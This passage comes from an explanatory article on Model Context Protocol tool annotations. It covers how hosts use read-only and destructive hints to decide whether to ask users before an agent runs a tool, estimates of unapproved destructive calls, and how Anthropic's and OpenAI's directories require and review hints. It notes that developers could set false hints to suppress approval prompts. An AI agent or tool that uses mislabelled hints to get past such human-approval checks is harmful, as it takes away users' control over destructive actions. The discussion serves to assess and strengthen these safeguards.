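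The filter also affects the 5.4% figure, because it missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full. When they include such tools, the share without approval is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. That is still far below today's share, which rises to 77.3% when calculated the same way.

### GitHub's read-only mode

Users tired of prompts can also remove the tools that cause them. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that leaves out tools that write data. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, about 17% of users have enabled it, and it is the closest thing in real use to a client that filters tools by their hints.

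The analogy is loose because the server applies the restriction itself, so the client doesn't have to rely on a hint and the user has to trust only GitHub. The post also doesn't explain how GitHub counted users or over what period. Still, the fact that one user in six accepts an assistant that can't even open a bug report suggests some demand for a simple switch. The rest may not know about the setting, or they may need an assistant that can make changes.

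### Are the remaining 5.4% false hints?

If every host prompted unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, the 5.4% of pairs that still ran unapproved would all involve a destructive tool with `destructiveHint: false` or `readOnlyHint: true` and no confirmation in the server. This is an inference from Yao and colleagues' definitions, because they don't break the figure down. The 5.4% is not necessarily the rate of false hints.

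Their definition of "destructive" includes sending messages, so an email tool with `destructiveHint: false` counts toward the 5.4% even though its hint is correct under the schema. A tool that renames a project can also count, and its `destructiveHint: false` is wrong under the schema but does little harm. The worrying cases are a deletion tool marked non-destructive and any of these tools marked read-only, because those hints are false under any definition.

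Based on the human check, about 12% of the tools counted as destructive are reversible or harmless. The share is probably higher among those marked non-destructive, because their developers may also have seen them as harmless. So the 5.4% could easily consist mostly of correct hints and harmless mistakes, and is best treated as an upper limit on dangerous false hints among the tools the filter selected.

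A host that wants to prompt the user before a tool sends an email has two options. It can skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only, as VS Code does and as the paper suggests for catching wrong values of `destructiveHint`. Or it can accept `destructiveHint: false` only from closed-world tools, as Codex CLI does, which results in fewer prompts.

The 5.4% estimate comes from hints collected when hardly any open-source host acted on them, so developers gained little by setting a false one. If every host adopted the rule, one wrong value would remove a prompt in all of them. Some developers with impatient users would probably take advantage of that, and the figure would grow unless somebody checked the hints.

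### What the directories require

Anthropic and OpenAI now do some of this checking. They run directories of tools, Anthropic for Claude and OpenAI for ChatGPT and Codex, and require tools to have hints to be listed.

Anthropic's directory policy requires servers to provide "all applicable annotations". Under the review criteria, every tool needs a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: true`, whichever applies. In its answers to developers, Anthropic lists missing annotations first among the reasons for rejection, at 30% of cases. The sample in those answers places `readOnlyHint` beside the tool's name instead of inside the `annotations` object, so a client that follows the schema would probably not find it.

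OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false. The submission form enforces this, and a developer quotes the error message for a missing value in *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. `idempotentHint` is optional, according to another post there, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*.

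The two companies don't use the same definitions, and neither follows the schema exactly:

- **Sending an email.** OpenAI counts a send that can't be undone as destructive, so the hint should be true. The schema's wording makes it false.
- **Adding a calendar entry.** OpenAI wants `destructiveHint: false` for writes that only add something. Anthropic wants `true` for tools that "modify or delete data", which could include adding to it.
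- **Reading a private account on someone else's server.** OpenAI allows `openWorldHint: false`, because being connected to the internet doesn't settle the question. Outreach marks all its tools as open-world for exactly that reason.

The calendar tool is a problem for developers who want to be listed in both directories, because a server normally sends the same hints to every client. For emails, OpenAI's definition is better for users than the schema's. If enough developers follow it, `destructiveHint: false` will gradually come to mean that a tool doesn't send irreversible messages, even if the specification doesn't change.

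Both directories also restrict tools that combine harmless and harmful operations. Anthropic rejects a tool that can fetch or delete depending on a method argument, and OpenAI wants each operation exposed as a separate tool. This avoids having one set of hints cover both kinds of call. Both directories also exclude tools that transfer money, which removes some of the riskiest cases.

Checking whether a hint is accurate is harder than checking whether it exists. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* includes mismatches between hints and tool behavior among the common reasons for rejection. If a tool is marked as writing but only reads, explaining this to the reviewer isn't enough. The developer has to correct the hint on the server and have the server scanned again. According to the guidelines, developers no longer have to justify each value in writing, though the review page still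 mentions justifications. A developer who disagrees with the automated review can appeal.

Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool only if the connector moves up to "Verified". Tools run the same way under either label, so a read-only hint that has passed only the automatic scan may let a tool run without prompting the user. Neither company explains how its automated check determines whether a hint is accurate.

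After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions again. If a description, schema or hint has changed, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes review. That would catch a developer who switches `readOnlyHint` from false to true. It wouldn't by itself catch new code behind an unchanged hint, because OpenAI keeps a copy only of the definition. Anthropic also continually reviews listed software and can demand corrections, but it warns users that the developer of a third-party connector can change its tools at any time.
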